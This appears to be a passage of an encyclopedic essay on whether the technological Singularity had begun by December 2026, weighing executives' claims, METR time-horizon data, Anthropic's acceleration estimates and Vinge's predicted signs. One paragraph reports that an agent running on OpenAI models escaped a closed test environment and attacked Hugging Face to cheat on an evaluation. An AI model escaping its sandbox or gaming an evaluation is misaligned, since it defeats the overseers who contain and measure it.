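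If unpredictability is only a possible consequence of superhuman intelligence, people can test it. Forecasters could answer in advance a few hundred yes-or-no questions about the first decade after superhuman minds arrive. Suppose they normally get 80% of such questions right and guessing would get 50%. A score of 65% would support Vinge's milder claim, while the strong claim would require a score close to 50%. The test would still miss developments nobody thought to ask about, the kind of ignorance that worried Vinge most.

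## Has the threshold been crossed, and how could anyone tell?

Since 2025, several heads of AI companies have said that the Singularity has begun or is about to begin. Whether they are right depends on what the term means, and some of them have used more than one definition.

### What Altman and Musk have claimed

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, opened his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In the next sentence he wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", so he did not think it existed yet. He also wrote that "in some big sense" ChatGPT was already more powerful than any human who had ever lived. His reason was that hundreds of millions of people rely on it, but people also rely on electricity grids, so this kind of power is influence rather than intelligence.

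Most of the essay fits the growth definition. Altman wrote that the singularity "happens bit by bit" and that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although "it's one smooth curve". This describes an exponential fairly but undermines his first sentence. A smooth exponential looks the same from every point, so it gives no reason to say that the takeoff had started by 2025 and not by 1995. The use of AI to build better AI was better evidence. Altman called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", because people still did much of the work.

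In July 2026 Altman went further and said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In a podcast released on 6 December, he said that people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). The December statement is compatible with his first one, about the event horizon, because anything falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before it reaches the singularity. But it doesn't fit with the July statement. AI did not get weaker between July and December, so Altman was using "singularity" either loosely or in a new sense.

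Altman's December remarks come closest to the threshold definition. He expected the next generation of models to invent things that were "just impossible to invent or discover before", and talked about models becoming much smarter than people. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, so that people can "make good predictions about the future". If an event horizon is a point of no return, he is assuming that people have not passed it.

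Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, had already used the same metaphor in February 2025, when he said that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity" (quoted by Klainerman). By January 2026, he was saying that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he described as a point of no return (LaPresse, 2026). Later that month, in Davos, he predicted AI "smarter than any human" by the end of 2026 or, at the latest, in 2027 (The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here*, 2026). Under the threshold definition, his claim that the Singularity has begun conflicts with his Davos prediction, because the Singularity cannot start before a greater-than-human mind exists.

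At the end of January, Musk called Moltbook, a new social network where AI agents post messages to one another, "just the very early stages of the singularity" and added that people use much less than a billionth of the Sun's power (Ma, 2026, in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). Power use is a measure of growth, and people are at the very bottom of that scale. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and a billionth of the Sun's output would be roughly 20,000 times as much. A civilisation of ordinary minds could reach that level with enough solar panels, and a superhuman mind might run on a single power station.

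Musk's Davos prediction is the most useful of his statements because it can be proved wrong. His record with such dates is poor. According to Electrek (2026), he predicted in 2024 that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026.

In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) suggested that the beginning might look like six days in November 2026, when mathematicians and AI companies released several major AI proofs and a historian using GPT-6 Astra took 22 minutes to name the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. The proofs are good evidence of superhuman ability. The sketchbook is weaker evidence, since art historians already identify artists, though they usually take longer.

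### Who denies it?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied to the July statements in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that none of the claimants had defined the term, then tried several definitions himself. He wrote that technology has not escaped human control, because people can still switch AI off. He added that people have not merged with machines, as Kurzweil predicts they will, and that they can still see some way into the future.

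To judge whether AI had met Good's definition, Marcus used a list of ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, taken from his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He counted at most two that AI could do at the time. This count predates the autumn's results in mathematics, so it may now be too low. Marcus did not rule out superintelligence, but he thought it would most likely not arrive this decade.

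In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Responding to the incident, Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping human control would be one part of the Singularity, but that the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. This agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. Jackson's conditions are in one way stricter than Vinge's definition, which a superhuman mind would meet even if it did only what people asked.

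In October, Klainerman argued that several different achievements are called self-improvement. AlphaZero got better at chess by playing against itself, but its method of learning stayed fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent, rewrites its own software and tests whether the changes help. AlphaEvolve proposes changes to algorithms, including some that developers use to train its underlying language model. Klainerman thinks none of these systems comes close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He compares them with attempts to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many parts of a cell but cannot get them to sustain one another.

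Klainerman's test is autonomy, meaning that a system would have to keep improving itself with only computing resources, power and data. An intelligence explosion might not need to meet such a demanding standard. If a hundred people directed a million artificial researchers and progress became fifty times faster, the system would fail the test, but most people would call the result an explosion.

The disagreement is only partly about definitions. In August, *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported on two South African experts who agreed on the test but reached different conclusions.

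### Time horizons

The best-known measurement of AI progress is METR's time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) sets that reliability at 50%. METR times skilled people on tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. If a model succeeds at 90% of the tasks that take people ten minutes, 50% of those that take four hours and 10% of those that take a week, its time horizon is four hours, even if the model finishes every task in a few minutes.

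In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase every year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the longest time horizon of a public model at 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure had been about one hour. If the trend continued, time horizons would reach 2,000 hours, a working year, in the autumn of 2028.

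The tasks are mostly about software, and a computer can check most of the answers. Developers can use such checks to train models as well as test them, so models tend to be unusually good at this kind of work. METR therefore added tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that people share METR's chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart alone cannot show that, because much knowledge work is more like designing an evaluation than fixing a program.

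Time horizons are also least informative about the achievements that matter most to the threshold definition. They use human working time as their unit, so when no human has completed a task, METR has to estimate how long a person would take. For the hardest problems, such as proving the Riemann hypothesis, that estimate would be little more than a guess.

### Scores and speeds

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so it can compare models that took different tests.

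No score on this index could show that a machine had crossed the threshold, because the index ranks models against one another and does not mark a human level. Its points may also be unequal, so a five-point gain at the top may represent more or less improvement than a five-point gain lower down.

This uncertainty affects the most important recent estimate of how fast AI is improving. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. This mainly means that the models were gaining about twice as many points a year on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

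Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate of the speedup as a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the estimate may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

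METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. For example, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Outsiders cannot properly check this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers.

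Anthropic has its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version of that report expressed less certainty, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

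On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The company's policy allows either basis, which is sensible for a safety rule that may need to take effect before the danger arrives. But because the announcement is not a measurement, it adds little to the evidence that AI progress has already doubled in speed.

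Even if the pace of progress has doubled, that is far from an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, which would compress years of progress into months or less. At double speed, two years of progress take one year. It is unclear whether the pace will keep rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and he noted that METR had seen no clear bottlenecks. But a single doubling looks much the same whether it is the first of many or the last, so an observer may need to see a long series of improvements to tell which it is.

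### Revenue and economic growth

Revenue is easier to measure than intelligence. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he had data for. A growth rate that rises every year suggests faster-than-exponential growth, like the hyperbola for world population.

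Todd's simpler explanation is that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic was becoming a larger part of the total. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 and triples every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year. Their total goes from 10 to 37, 181 and 1,243. It grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The total can never grow faster than tenfold a year, so it does not approach infinity at any date.

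Revenue at a few companies is also a poor substitute for output across the whole economy. World output still grows by a few per cent a year, and Nordhaus's 2021 tests found no sign of an approaching economic singularity. Altman doubts that output would reveal one. In December he said that AI lowers prices so much that "GDP may go down" while people's lives get much better. If he is right, a definition based on output growth could miss a large improvement in living standards.

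### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge described signs that would appear as the Singularity approached, some in his 1993 essay and others in his 1998 replies.

In 1993 Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work. This has clearly begun, since AI agents now complete software tasks that take skilled people a day or more. Altman also points to start-ups in which two or three founders direct a huge number of AI agents. In 1998 Vinge added a stricter sign, "true, persistent technological unemployment", by which he meant more than jobs moving to new sectors. The evidence for that is much weaker. Marcus quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that large employers were hiring again, partly because AI had cost more and done less than they had expected. Neither hiring by a few employers nor a sudden wave of layoffs would settle the matter, because it takes several years to tell whether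 unemployment is persistent.

Vinge also expected radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. He wrote in 1993 that the time this took had shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he wondered whether he was just losing his imagination with age. Altman similarly wrote in 2025 that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". Nobody seems to have measured this change, and it would be a poor test because phones and social media spread ideas quickly without superhuman intelligence.

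A third sign was that the most effective research organisations would no longer suffer crippling shortages of scientists and engineers. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running AI coding agents for 3.1 workdays per human workday. Li and colleagues warn that this figure measures how long the agents run, not how much useful research they do. OpenAI itself reported that human direction was still important.

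Outside the AI companies, it is harder to tell whether the shortage has eased. Altman wrote in 2025 that scientists were already reporting being two or three times as productive as before, but they were estimating their own productivity.

If AI helps scientists think of ideas faster than they can test them, the shortage could shift from thinkers to experiments. According to Sanders, Altman acknowledged in December that experts disagree about how much AI can speed up biology, because experiments take time and data are scarce.

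Vinge's fourth sign has come true most clearly. In 1998 he wrote that he would bet against the Singularity if programmers kept building deterministic systems and calling it "software engineering", but that it was probably coming if they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods for very powerful hardware. He thought that in ten or fifteen years animal or biological terms might best describe the most powerful systems. Developers now train neural networks instead of writing out rules, and the resulting models often give different answers to the same question. METR describes their abilities with success rates, as a trainer might describe a dog's. The agent that attacked Hugging Face showed the kind of "animal unpredictability" that Vinge thought people would have to accept.

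This impressive forecast is only modest evidence that a greater-than-human mind is near, because neural networks could have stopped improving once they could sort photographs and filter spam.

### Signs of failure

Vinge also asked what people would see if the Singularity was not coming. One sign he gave was a series of large software projects collapsing because nobody could manage their complexity. But he pointed out that some of these failures would happen in either case, which makes them weak evidence.

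His main candidate for a barrier was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which implies that software improves only linearly while computing power grows exponentially. An index on which the best models gained the same number of points every year would fit this law. Time horizons grow tenfold a year, so they look exponential, even though both measures could describe the same models over the same period.

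Vinge himself called his law "a bungle" as he had stated it, because he had not said how to measure the effectiveness of software. Without a measure, the same progress can be a sign of failure or success.

### Can a claim without a date be shown false?

Unlike a definition, the prediction that greater-than-human intelligence will arrive someday can be true or false. One clear example would prove it, but no amount of waiting would disprove it, because the first such mind could still appear later. The philosopher Karl Popper observed that the same is true of any claim that something exists somewhere, at some time.

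Vinge's definition makes the Singularity especially hard to rule out because it allows several routes to superhuman intelligence. Even if somebody proved that computers could never surpass people, biologists might still improve the human brain. Somebody would also have to rule out networks and close links between people and computers.

The prediction can still become less likely as time passes without its coming true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that greater-than-human intelligence is achievable and, if it is, an 80% chance that it will arrive by 2040. If 2040 passes without it, the chance that it is achievable falls from 50% to about 17%. This reasoning works only for people who commit to some expectation about timing, so those who say only "someday" never have to change their minds.

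Some people have made predictions that can be checked against a date. Musk predicted at Davos that a machine would be smarter than every human by the start of 2028. Marcus predicted that this would not happen this decade. Vinge said he would be surprised if the threshold came after 2030.

A long plateau in AI capabilities would be the strongest evidence against the prediction itself. For example, developers might increase the computing power behind their models a thousandfold over ten years, try many new methods, and still have models that cannot design a useful evaluation. That would be hard to explain if greater-than-human intelligence were close, though it would not prove that such intelligence is impossible.

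Claims that the Singularity has already begun need a test too. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the transformation is as gradual as Altman describes, people can treat every new capability as another sign that it has arrived. Nothing a machine does or fails to do would then count against the claim. Sanders writes that the singularity has "no agreed measurable threshold", but people could agree on one for a particular purpose, as Marcus and Brundage did when they listed the tasks for their bet.

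A similar test could measure the judgement that models seem to lack. METR could mix evaluations designed by AI with evaluations designed by its best researchers, hide who designed which, and ask its staff to choose the most useful. If they regularly chose the AI's designs, and similar tests in law, medicine and engineering gave the same result, it would be hard to deny that machines had surpassed people. If the staff kept choosing the researchers' designs, the machines' success in mathematics would show superhuman ability in that field only.

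### The verdict under each definition

The evidence from December 2026 is mixed on whether the threshold has been crossed. Machines have proved theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, and they match or beat skilled people on many coding tasks. But they still do worse than skilled people at some open-ended research, so they do not yet have the kind of lead over humans that humans have over squirrels.

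| Definition | Criterion | Best evidence, December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | Far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity | METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful | Not met |
| Threshold definition (Vinge) | A greater-than-human mind exists | AI proofs of famous theorems, but weak judgement in open-ended research | Met in parts of mathematics, not clearly met overall |
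| Intelligence explosion (Chan and colleagues) | AI compresses years of progress into months or less | Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before | Not met, though progress has probably sped up |
| Strict growth definition | A measured quantity becomes infinite | Population is finite, and time horizons are growing exponentially | Not met |
| Kurzweil's Singularity | People merge with AI and multiply their intelligence by 2045 | No such merger has happened | Not met, and not yet due |
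| Economic growth definition | Output grows many times faster than today | World output grows by a few per cent a year | Not met |
| Prediction horizon | People cannot foresee what comes next | Altman has no confident prediction for 2029, but others still make dated forecasts | Depends on who is asked |
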